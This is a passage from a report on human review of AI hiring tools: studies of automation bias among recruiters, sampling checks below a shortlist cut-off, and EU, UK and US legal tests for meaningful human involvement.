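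Recording reasons helps earlier, when a recruiter overrides the tool. The form could offer four choices: the tool misread something, I know something that isn't in the application, the criterion is wrong, or I prefer this candidate. The recruiter should then add a sentence of evidence that a colleague can check, such as "Her referee confirmed that she led the move" rather than "better fit". A misreading should go to the vendor as a fault, and a wrong criterion to the hiring manager as a proposed edit. The other two answers should affect only this candidate and not change the tool. Reasons also make the override rate easier to interpret, because ten misread CVs and ten personal preferences call for different remedies. Recruiters could still present a preference as knowledge, but they would have to write something false under their own name.

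Anything the tool does learn should expire, by default on the day the vacancy closes. A preference could carry over to a similar job if the new hiring manager agrees. Without an expiry date, a recruiter's preference for candidates from one competitor, formed while filling an urgent post in spring, may still affect shortlists the following winter, after that recruiter has left.

Vendors need to plan the undo feature from the start. Reversing a change to the weights is easy if the software saved the old ones. Removing the influence of one recruiter's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining it without them, so the vendor should store each piece of feedback separately, with a name and date. After an undo, the tool should rank everyone again and list the people whose places had depended on the deleted feedback. If any of them have since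 been rejected, the recruiter has to write and ask whether they are still interested.

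## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Checkpoints and corrections only help if the reviewer notices the AI's mistake. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed felt in control of their decisions, but that doesn't show how many errors they would catch. Three experiments and one large set of field records provide better evidence, though their results differ.

### People who copied a biased AI

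In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the US to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from construction manager to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with about equally good work histories, whose names and student societies signalled their race. Two were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who passed over that person had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

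Each participant did one round without AI. In three more rounds, a simulated AI recommended candidates with no bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The researchers based the moderate level on tests of three real language models, which preferred White candidates, and reversed the direction of the bias for some participants. The severe version recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the estimated chance, based on 1,526 decisions, that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

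| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured the other group about three-quarters of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices were as skewed as its recommendations. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less skewed than its recommendations.

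In exploratory comparisons, a low opinion of the AI gave people only limited protection against its bias. Among people who called the recommendations poor, an AI that recommended no White candidates for high-status jobs still made them 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates. People who said the recommendations didn't matter to them mostly resisted severe bias that matched common stereotypes, but not severe bias that contradicted those stereotypes.

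Before screening candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test made their choices about 13 percentage points less stereotypical. For example, they chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no single comparison was, so the benefit is uncertain. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, which suggests any benefit came from being reminded about stereotypes.

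The participants came from an online panel and were not recruiters. They chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original rounds, and the researchers discarded those rounds. The design also made following the AI unusually reasonable, because four candidates were equally good and a recommendation was a convenient way to choose between them. Nobody can recognise a moderate bias from one list. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people pass on a hidden bias than that they miss obvious errors.

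### HR professionals who followed fair and biased AI equally

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The 706 in HR saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to "hire". The applicants were real people who had earlier solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. Participants earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums.

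The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two tools equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. How much they said they had relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it.

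The generic AI still influenced participants, and those using it chose fewer Italians. The published paper also reports that participants favoured women when working alone and men when using the generic AI. In its detailed results, the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), describes that reversal only among male participants. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

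HR participants rejected many of the AI's recommendations but did not reliably catch the bad ones. They chose people who had solved an average of 59 sums without AI and 60 with either tool, no better than choosing at random. If they had always followed the AI's recommendations, the average would have been 61 with the fair AI and 65 with the generic one. These two figures probably overstate how well the tools perform, because the researchers had trained the tools on the same pool of applicants.

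In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right, neither of which an employer provides by asking reviewers to "use their judgement".

### Does a better AI make reviewers less careful?

A reviewer has less reason to check a tool that is usually right. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple model of this. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking an application takes effort equal to C but always reveals whether the candidate is suitable. After seeing the AI's recommendation, the reviewer estimates the chance that the candidate is suitable. Checking is worthwhile only if that estimate is between C and 1 − C.

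If C is 0.2, the reviewer checks when the chance is between 20% and 80%, and follows the AI the rest of the time. A more accurate AI leaves fewer cases in that range, so the reviewer checks less often and misses the errors that remain among the confident recommendations. In this model, a more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse joint decisions, unless it is perfect.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. They had to decide whether each applicant's maths ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and only the other 32 counted towards the results. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI tools, and told those with a tool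 how accurate it was.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the 75% tool than with the 85% one, but the evidence is thin. The one-point difference in right answers could easily be chance, and the difference is only borderline significant on a second measure that also counts recruiters' confidence. The difference in time is much clearer.

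Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that the recruiters received different descriptions of the tools. The better tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". This difference in wording may have affected how carefully the recruiters worked.

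The 85% tool alone would have been about 11 percentage points more accurate than the recruiters who used it, because for every 100 applications they overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Recruiters with the 75% tool overruled about as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so they were about as accurate as the tool alone. Even the recruiters who knew their tool was almost always right overruled it 15% of the time.

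Collins concludes that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for guessing a maths score from a short application, but it doesn't follow for a real vacancy, where the recruiter may have spoken to the candidate or know that a criterion is wrong. Employers should expect a good tool's remaining errors to be hard for recruiters to catch and should test for them separately, rather than buy a worse tool to keep recruiters attentive.

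### More balanced choices at a Danish job portal

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates in a list that the recruiter could skip. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 vacancies, and could then search for more people themselves.

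Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a selection-rate ratio, which is the share of one group selected divided by the share of another:

ratio = (women selected ÷ women available) ÷ (men selected ÷ men available)

Suppose the 400 applicants in the invented vacancy are 200 women and 200 men, and the tool shortlists 16 women and 24 men. It has selected 8% of the women and 12% of the men, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.67. A ratio of 1 means that women and men are equally likely to be selected, and a lower ratio means that women are less likely to be.

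| Candidates at Jobindex | Average female-to-male ratio |
| --- | --- |
| AI's top candidates, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, people from the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, people from later searches | 0.876 |

The AI's "top candidates" are the highest-ranked people on its list, limited to the number the recruiter contacted. Contacting them automatically would have produced the least balanced result, while recruiters who used both the list and their own searches achieved the best balance. Their advantage over recruiters who skipped the list was 0.041, based on the paper's table, although the paper's text gives it as 0.063.

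That advantage may have little to do with the AI, because recruiters chose when to look at the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job seemed. On the vacancies where they looked, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. The average across all vacancies was 0.699, so the ratio on the ones they skipped must have been roughly 0.68. The AI's picks were about 0.03 more balanced on the vacancies where recruiters looked, even before recruiters acted, so differences between the jobs could explain much of the 0.041 advantage.

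The comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. The ratio was 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from the AI's list, compared with 0.710 among the AI's top candidates. Recruiters couldn't see names, photos or gender, so it isn't clear how they reached the higher ratio. CVs contain other clues to gender, and careful reading may also have found well-suited women whom the AI had ranked too low. The AI may have learned some of its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

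The high ratio in later searches could also reflect who was left to find. The list contained relatively more men, so recruiters had already contacted many of the suitable men before they began searching. More of the remaining suitable people would then have been women. Kaya and Bogers instead suggest that seeing the list influenced how recruiters searched, but they couldn't observe how.

A selection can be balanced without being accurate. The researchers compared selections with all the CVs online, not just those of qualified people, so a ratio below 1 could partly reflect which jobs were open. Jobindex, where Kaya works, knows how candidates replied but not who was hired. More balanced selections got no fewer positive replies.

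### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wilson and colleagues measured preferences between equally good candidates, Dell'Acqua measured accuracy, and Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance. A recruiter could improve the gender balance of a list while removing some of its best candidates, and only a study with known right answers would show that.

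The time reviewers have probably affects how many mistakes they catch. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had less than a minute per CV. Jobindex recruiters opened about 24 CVs per vacancy and contacted about 23 people, and the ratio was higher for candidates whose CVs they opened than for those they only saw, and highest for those they contacted. But extra time can't help much if the application lacks the information needed to judge it correctly. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 50% more time on each application with the 75% tool and were only slightly more accurate than those with no AI.

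Hiring expertise explains less than one might hope about who catches the AI's mistakes. The people who copied the AI most closely were not recruiters. However, the HR professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment chose no better than chance, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made a good tool's results worse. Both groups of professionals were doing artificial tasks in which knowledge of a real job was of little use.

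Whether reviewers could see personal details is a more promising explanation. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made race easy to see, and Gaudeul and colleagues listed gender and nationality beside each applicant. Jobindex hid such details, which made it harder for recruiters to act on their own biases or adopt the AI's.

Jobindex recruiters could also look beyond the AI's list, whereas people in all three experiments could only accept or reject the candidates they were shown. None of the four studies randomly varied time, expertise, visible names or freedom to search, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

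### Checking below the cut-off

In the invented vacancy, a recruiter can't find the 12 suitable people below the cut-off by reading the shortlist more carefully. Careful reading can't do much about the gender imbalance either. The list has 16 women and 24 men, so the recruiter can reach parity without adding anyone only by removing eight more men than women, whether or not they are suitable.

The remedy is to read a random sample of the other 360 applications. At three minutes each, the choices look like this:

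| Applications read | Time | Missed people found, on average | Chance of finding none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1.5 hours | 1 | 35% |
| 60 | 3 hours | 2 | 11% |
| 120 | 6 hours | 4 | Under 1% |

Sixty is a reasonable number for one large vacancy, because a sample of 30 finds nobody about a third of the time.

If a recruiter checks 60 people below the cut-off and finds nobody suitable, there could still be up to 16 suitable people there, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding two suggests that there are about 12 in all, though there could be anywhere from two to nearly 40. Adding only those two to the shortlist would still leave out about ten others. The recruiter should look for what the two have in common, such as a job title the tool didn't recognise, and have the tool rescore everyone once the cause is fixed.

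These figures hold only if the sample is random. A recruiter who also reads the applications just below the cut-off should count those separately, because suitable people are probably more common there. Otherwise the tool will appear to miss more people than it does.

### A procedure for reviewing a shortlist

The procedure below combines these findings. No one has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Evidence |
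| --- | --- |
| 1. Before using the tool, calculate the selection-rate ratio for its own lists and investigate any imbalance. | Tested in part. In experiments, less biased recommendations generally led to less biased choices. |
| 2. Hide names, photos and other personal details from the reviewer. | Plausible. Jobindex did this throughout, so there is no comparison. |
| 3. Mix the 40 shortlisted applications with 60 random ones from below the cut-off. Hide the scores. | The sampling arithmetic is sound. Whether mixing and hiding make reviewers more accurate is untested here. |
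| 4. Allow about three minutes per application and record a yes or no for each. | Plausible. More time went with better balance at Jobindex, but did not clearly improve accuracy in Dell’Acqua's experiment. |
| 5. Show the tool's results and check each disagreement against the application. | Plausible. Recruiters who overruled a good tool freely made it worse. |
| 6. Search the remaining applications using different words. | Field evidence from Jobindex, with an uncertain cause. |
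| 7. Compare the ratio before and after review across many vacancies, and tell reviewers how their decisions turned out. | Plausible. Reviewers asked for feedback, but no study tested its effect. |

Reading the 100 applications takes five hours. Step 3 mixes rejected applications with others because a reviewer who knows that a pile contains only rejected ones will probably expect to find nothing in it.

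Recording a decision before seeing the tool's result gives the employer something to compare, but it won't make the reviewer independent of the tool. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people first decided alone, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them. In step 5, the reviewer should therefore settle a disagreement with the tool by pointing to a fact in the application or adding one that the tool didn't have. If neither is possible, a colleague who hasn't seen the score can read the application.

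For step 7, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. One vacancy provides too little data for this, because on a shortlist of 16 women and 24 men, moving two people can change the ratio noticeably. An employer could also have reviewers take a short bias test first, but the evidence for that is one uncertain result from people who weren't recruiters.

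If a reviewer approves every shortlist unchanged for months, either the tool is very good or the reviewer has stopped checking. The employer can find out which by occasionally planting an application with a known error in the tool's summary, such as one year of experience when the CV shows five, and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

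## What the law counts as real human review

Most legal rules on AI hiring tools concern whether a reviewer could have caught a mistake, not whether they did. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the people who copied a biased AI were able to read every CV and ignore any recommendation, so they might well have satisfied several of these rules.

The legal effect of human review also depends on where the employer is. Under the EU's AI Act, employers will have to provide human review but gain no exemption by doing so. Under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, a real review takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. In New York City, the effect depends on how much weight the tool's output carries.

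### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes tools for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, and adding a checkpoint doesn't change that. For example, the European Commission counts a tool that produces a "top 5" as high-risk even if recruiters are free to review, override or add to the list, because the tool's scores are a primary input to the decision. Tools that find candidates online or score their answers are high-risk too. Tools that only schedule interviews, acknowledge applications or check a licence against an official register are exempt.

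These examples match the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines* also concludes that human intervention alone does not take a recruitment tool out of the high-risk class.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools. A tool already on the EU market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Hiring software changes often, so many tools may lose this exemption quickly, though vendors could dispute whether a new language model is a significant design change. A buyer can avoid that dispute by requiring compliance in the contract.

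Vendors and employers already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the July amendments make clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the vendor, to build a tool that people can oversee. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the tool's output. For a ranking tool, this probably means showing the evidence and uncertainty behind each score, letting recruiters add and move candidates, and providing a stop button that also holds unsent messages and rejections. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric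 identification, so one reviewer is enough in hiring.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also tell candidates that it is using the tool in decisions about them, and keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls those logs. An approval log that records only a name and a time may meet the storage rule, but it would be little evidence of whether the reviewer had the necessary competence, training, authority or support.

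The awareness duty is the weakest part of this scheme. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy the duty's wording, but in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who knew exactly what the AI was missing still leaned towards its recommendation.

### When a score is already the decision

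EU data protection law already applies to hiring tools, regardless of any changes to the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples include "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what counts as such a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

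The court held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If calculating the score didn't count as a decision, applicants would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

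A hiring vendor that calls its ranking "decision support" makes much the same argument as SCHUFA did. In the invented vacancy, the recruiter reads the 40 shortlisted applications and removes 12 people, overriding the tool's recommendation in 30% of those cases. She follows it for all 360 people below the cut-off. Her overall rate of agreement is 97%, but that average obscures the difference between the two groups, because the ranking is probably only advice about the 40 but a decision about the 360.

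Sampling doesn't solve this. If the recruiter reads 60 random applications from below the cut-off and advances two of them, she has decided those 60 cases herself, but the tool's ranking still determines the outcome of the 300 applications nobody has read.

Applying the ruling to hiring requires caution for two reasons. First, the court stressed that the case involved three parties, whereas a hiring vendor often processes applications purely on the employer's instructions. The employer would then be responsible for the automated decision, though this makes little difference to the rejected candidate. Second, the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A recruiter who reads all 360 applications and rejects 350 agrees with the tool 97% of the time, even though she has decided every case. To defend itself, an employer therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did as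 well as how often they agreed with the tool.

If the ranking is the decision, the employer may use it only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the candidate has explicitly consented. Consent is doubtful in hiring because someone who wants the job can hardly refuse. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift them automatically, but necessity is harder to argue when there are only 400.

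Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, candidates can also demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the result. The designer therefore has to give rejected candidates a way to reach a person who can see how the tool scored them and reopen the case. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so employers should check the current text before relying on an exception.

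### The United Kingdom

Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains that the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they involve special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The ICO says an employer that automates a decision without meaningful human involvement must apply the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR.

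Many employers seem to have automated decisions without choosing to. The ICO's key finding was that many of those using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) presents this as something the evidence showed, not just as likely, and warns that enforcement may follow. According to Burges Salmon's *You're hired*, rejecting an application outright has a significant enough effect to trigger the safeguards, including the right to request human review.

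The UK approach is also strict about partial review. Browne Jacobson advises employers to have a person review every candidate at a given stage, because selective or ad hoc involvement may not give the protection they expect. On that view, a recruiter who reviews only the 40 shortlisted candidates has not provided human review for the whole screening stage.

Employers that automate rejections need to tell applicants so, explain how to challenge the result and have someone ready to handle challenges. The ICO also expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq. These details could change because they date from when the guidance was still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a final version was expected later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*.

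### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". Under rules the city adopted in 2023, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a human decision.

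If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the others. It would not apply if the score had a weight of 30% and the others 35% each. But it would still apply if the employer used the score alone to decide who reaches the interview, whatever the weights are later. A designer should therefore record how the employer uses the score at every stage. If recruiters simply "take everything into account", an outsider will find it very hard to tell whether the law applies.

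The law doesn't require a human reviewer. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much like the selection-rate ratio used at Jobindex.

California has two sets of rules that treat human review differently. The state's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated systems that make hiring decisions or help people make them, so a person's involvement doesn't exempt a tool. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

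The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, which are mostly larger ones. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is the clearest definition of human involvement in any of these laws, and a designer could use it almost unchanged as a specification for a checkpoint.

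Without that involvement, a business has to notify candidates before using the tool, answer requests about how it was used and, unless an exception applies, let people opt out. As adopted in 2025, the rules give businesses already using such tools until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### Colorado and the Workday case

Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* reports that the governor signed the new version on 14 May 2026, and that it generally applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. According to Ogletree, it covers both a tool's developers and the employers that use it if the tool "materially influences" a decision in an area such as employment.

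A ranking that determines which applications a recruiter reads seems to qualify, even if she makes the final choice. Employers should be ready to explain a result and have a person reconsider it, but the details may still change. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosure requirements by the day the law takes effect.

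*Mobley v. Workday* tests older discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate against applicants like him. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court has let him proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent. As in the SCHUFA case, the company supplying the ranking may not be able to leave all responsibility with the company using it.

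In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. It relied on the allegation of a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Workday can contest that grouping after the two sides exchange evidence.

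Workday has also argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which is when a practice harms one group more than another. Such claims don't require proof of intent. The judge disagreed with Workday, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July 2026 that she had refused to let the company appeal the point immediately. Two weeks earlier, she had let claims under California law go ahead.

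The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The case still matters for anyone designing a checkpoint, because a disparate-impact claim concerns which applicants are selected. If a tool selects fewer older applicants and a recruiter approves its list unchanged, her approval does not correct the imbalance. The system should therefore store the tool's recommendation separately from the person's decision, so the employer can measure the effect of each.

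### A click-through and a substantive approval

This comparison covers what four of these regimes require of the reviewer. It leaves out New York City because the city sets no standard for reviewers, and Colorado because its rules are so new.

| Test | EU AI Act | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | California privacy rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to change the outcome | Required | Implied, since a score that settles nearly every case is itself the decision | Required, before the outcome takes effect | Required |
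| Competence | Required, with training | Not defined in Article 22 | Required | Must be able to interpret the output |
| Information | The tool's limits and how to read its output | Not defined in Article 22 | Enough for active involvement | The output and other relevant information |
| Time | No minimum, but "necessary support" | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum, but must analyse the output |
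| Records | Logs for at least six months | Must be able to show compliance | Must be able to show compliance | Four years under the separate employment rules |

Suppose a recruiter sees the message "360 candidates not recommended", clicks "approve" after 40 seconds, and the software sends 360 rejections. She is experienced and has the authority to refuse, so she passes the first two tests. But she sees none of the applications, spends about a ninth of a second on each person, and leaves a record containing only her name and the time. The rejections would almost certainly count as automated decisions in the UK and California, and probably would in the EU under the SCHUFA ruling.

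Now suppose she opens the application ranked 212th. She reads it for three minutes, checks the tool's marks against the CV and notices that the tool missed a relevant volunteer post. She decides the post doesn't make up for a missing licence that the job requires, rejects the applicant and writes down why. The result is the same as with the click, but this time a person made the decision, and it should pass all five tests.

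That approval covers only one applicant, and reviewing all 360 this way would take 18 hours. A UK employer that won't spend the time can instead tell applicants that software rejected them and offer a proper human review on request. If one in 20 asks, the recruiter has 18 applications to read, which takes just under an hour. An employer in the EU would first need one of the three exceptions.

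## Evidence that these features raise trust and adoption

Employers have a legal reason to add checkpoints and corrections. Vendors also argue that recruiters will trust, and therefore use, a tool they can control. Prashanthi Padmanabhan of LinkedIn told LeadDev that it is "hard to give control to a black box". For that reason, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant shows users what it is doing and lets them rate its answers.

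Most of the research is about stated trust and reliance, while a vendor mainly wants to know whether customers will buy the tool and keep it.

### What recruiters say

Two sets of interviews from before ChatGPT are now mostly of historical interest, but they deal directly with control. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in the summer of 2020. Some complained that they couldn't steer the software that found candidates. After one approved several people from Google, the tool "stopped giving me anyone else but Googlers". A technical recruiter refused to rate any suggestions because she shared her employer's account and feared her votes would change what colleagues saw. Another participant distrusted the data, which included duplicate accounts and outdated contact details.

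Li and colleagues conclude that weak control and doubtful data can make recruiters reluctant to use AI. The individual cases are more mixed. The recruiter whose tool focused too heavily on Google had also paid for AI sourcing software himself when his employer wouldn't, because it saved him time. The technical recruiter used ZipRecruiter and LinkedIn every day but searched by hand to "skirt the AI functionality". A vendor's usage figures would have counted her as a regular user even though she avoided the AI.

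Two other participants stopped using their tools mainly for reasons other than control. One decided the software wasn't worth the cost because he could do the same work himself with a little more time. The other gave up on an assessment tool because candidates didn't finish the tests and the recordings were poor.

In *Trusting AI*, Ala-Luopa, Koivunen and colleagues asked 15 Finnish recruitment experts between December 2020 and February 2021 what they expected from AI. The experts mainly discussed filling individual posts, not mass hiring. A public-sector recruiter wanted people to be able to monitor the AI and intervene "all the time". This is close to a request for checkpoints, but the recruiter was imagining a tool and might not use such a feature in practice.

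One participant said their sourcing firm had experimented with automation but dropped the result because it wasn't fully reliable, so staff still had to go through every applicant by hand. They had complete control over the tool's output. A checkpoint like this can make an unreliable tool safer, but the tool isn't worth buying if staff have to check every applicant themselves.

Ala-Luopa and colleagues also question whether designers should try to raise trust at all. They recommend aiming for appropriate trust, or even distrust, so that experts remain critical. By that standard, a feature fails if it makes recruiters trust good and bad recommendations equally.

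In more recent interviews, including those by Surati and colleagues, recruiters describe AI as an ordinary part of the job. In *Human Resource Professionals’ Perceptions of Adopting Artificial Intelligence in the Recruitment Process*, Nguyen (2025) found that ten HR professionals in New Zealand saw AI as a productivity aid that would not replace them. Their concerns were more ethical than technical. The SHRM and LinkedIn surveys are larger, but their figures on current use and future plans don't show why people use AI.

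None of these interviews or surveys compared recruiters who had a particular feature with similar recruiters who didn't, so they are better evidence of what annoys recruiters than of what would change their behaviour.

### Trusting a person but following an algorithm

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) tested both trust and reliance and found that they moved in opposite directions. The researchers asked 694 French professionals who screen applications to compare two fictional candidates for an HR manager's job, one who matched the job description and one who was clearly weaker. A control group received no advice. The others received a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm made by a fictional start-up. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice and whether it favoured the stronger candidate.

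Participants rated the human's advice 0.44 points more trustworthy on a nine-point scale. But when the advice was wrong, they followed the algorithm's more often than the human's.

| Advice | Share who preferred the weaker candidate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from a person | 40.0% |
| Wrong advice from an algorithm | 55.4% |

More than a third of the professionals in the control group chose the weaker candidate without any help, so the algorithm's bad advice accounts for about 20 of the 55 percentage points. Correct advice from either source did not significantly widen the gap between the scores people gave the two candidates, so the algorithm had no detectable benefit when it was right.

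In an exploratory analysis, participants with more recruitment expertise were more likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice, though people who had used such tools at work trusted its advice slightly less than those who hadn't.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux caution that some participants may have assumed the algorithm had detected something they had missed. The experiment involved only one decision between two short CVs, and it predates today's chat assistants. Every participant could read both CVs and had the final say, so the experiment did not vary approval or editing. A checkpoint provides roughly the same control, which didn't stop participants from following advice they rated as less trustworthy.

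*Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (2020) seems to contradict this. Its 135 recruitment professionals made 20 hiring choices each and gave more weight to a human colleague's recommendation than to an algorithm's. This may be because they were comparing the two kinds of advice, while each person in the French experiment received only one. A recruiter working through an AI shortlist usually has no human recommendation to compare it with, which is closer to the French experiment.

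### LinkedIn's figures for Hiring Assistant

LinkedIn reports large gains for recruiters who use its agent, and all the figures are the company's own. Kell (2025), in *No one can clearly define an AI agent*, reported in April that candidates accepted 36% of messages when recruiters used Hiring Assistant, compared with 28% when recruiters searched by hand. Daniel Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, gave a second set of figures in a conference speech, which ERE Weekly described as preliminary results from pilots. DeRose, in *LinkedIn’s first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year*, gives slightly different numbers, for more than 500 companies and 8,000 early users. The May 2026 update comes from a LinkedIn announcement in HR Tech Feed's *LinkedIn announces new model enhancements for Hiring Assistant*.

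| Source | Date | Increase in message acceptance | Reduction in profiles viewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kell | April 2025 | 29% (36% against 28%) | – |
| ERE Weekly | 2025 | 69% | 62% |
| DeRose | 2025 | 73% | 62% |
| HR Tech Feed | May 2026 | 66% | 81% |

Message acceptance measures the behavior of candidates, who do not know whether a recruiter approved the message or corrected the search behind it. Other parts of the product could also explain the gain. HR Brew's *Technically HR* (June 2024) reported that LinkedIn credited AI-assisted messages alone with a 40% improvement. A few months later, Josh Bersin's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Race With LinkedIn Hiring Assistant* (2024) reported gains of 44% from messages and 18% from AI-based search.

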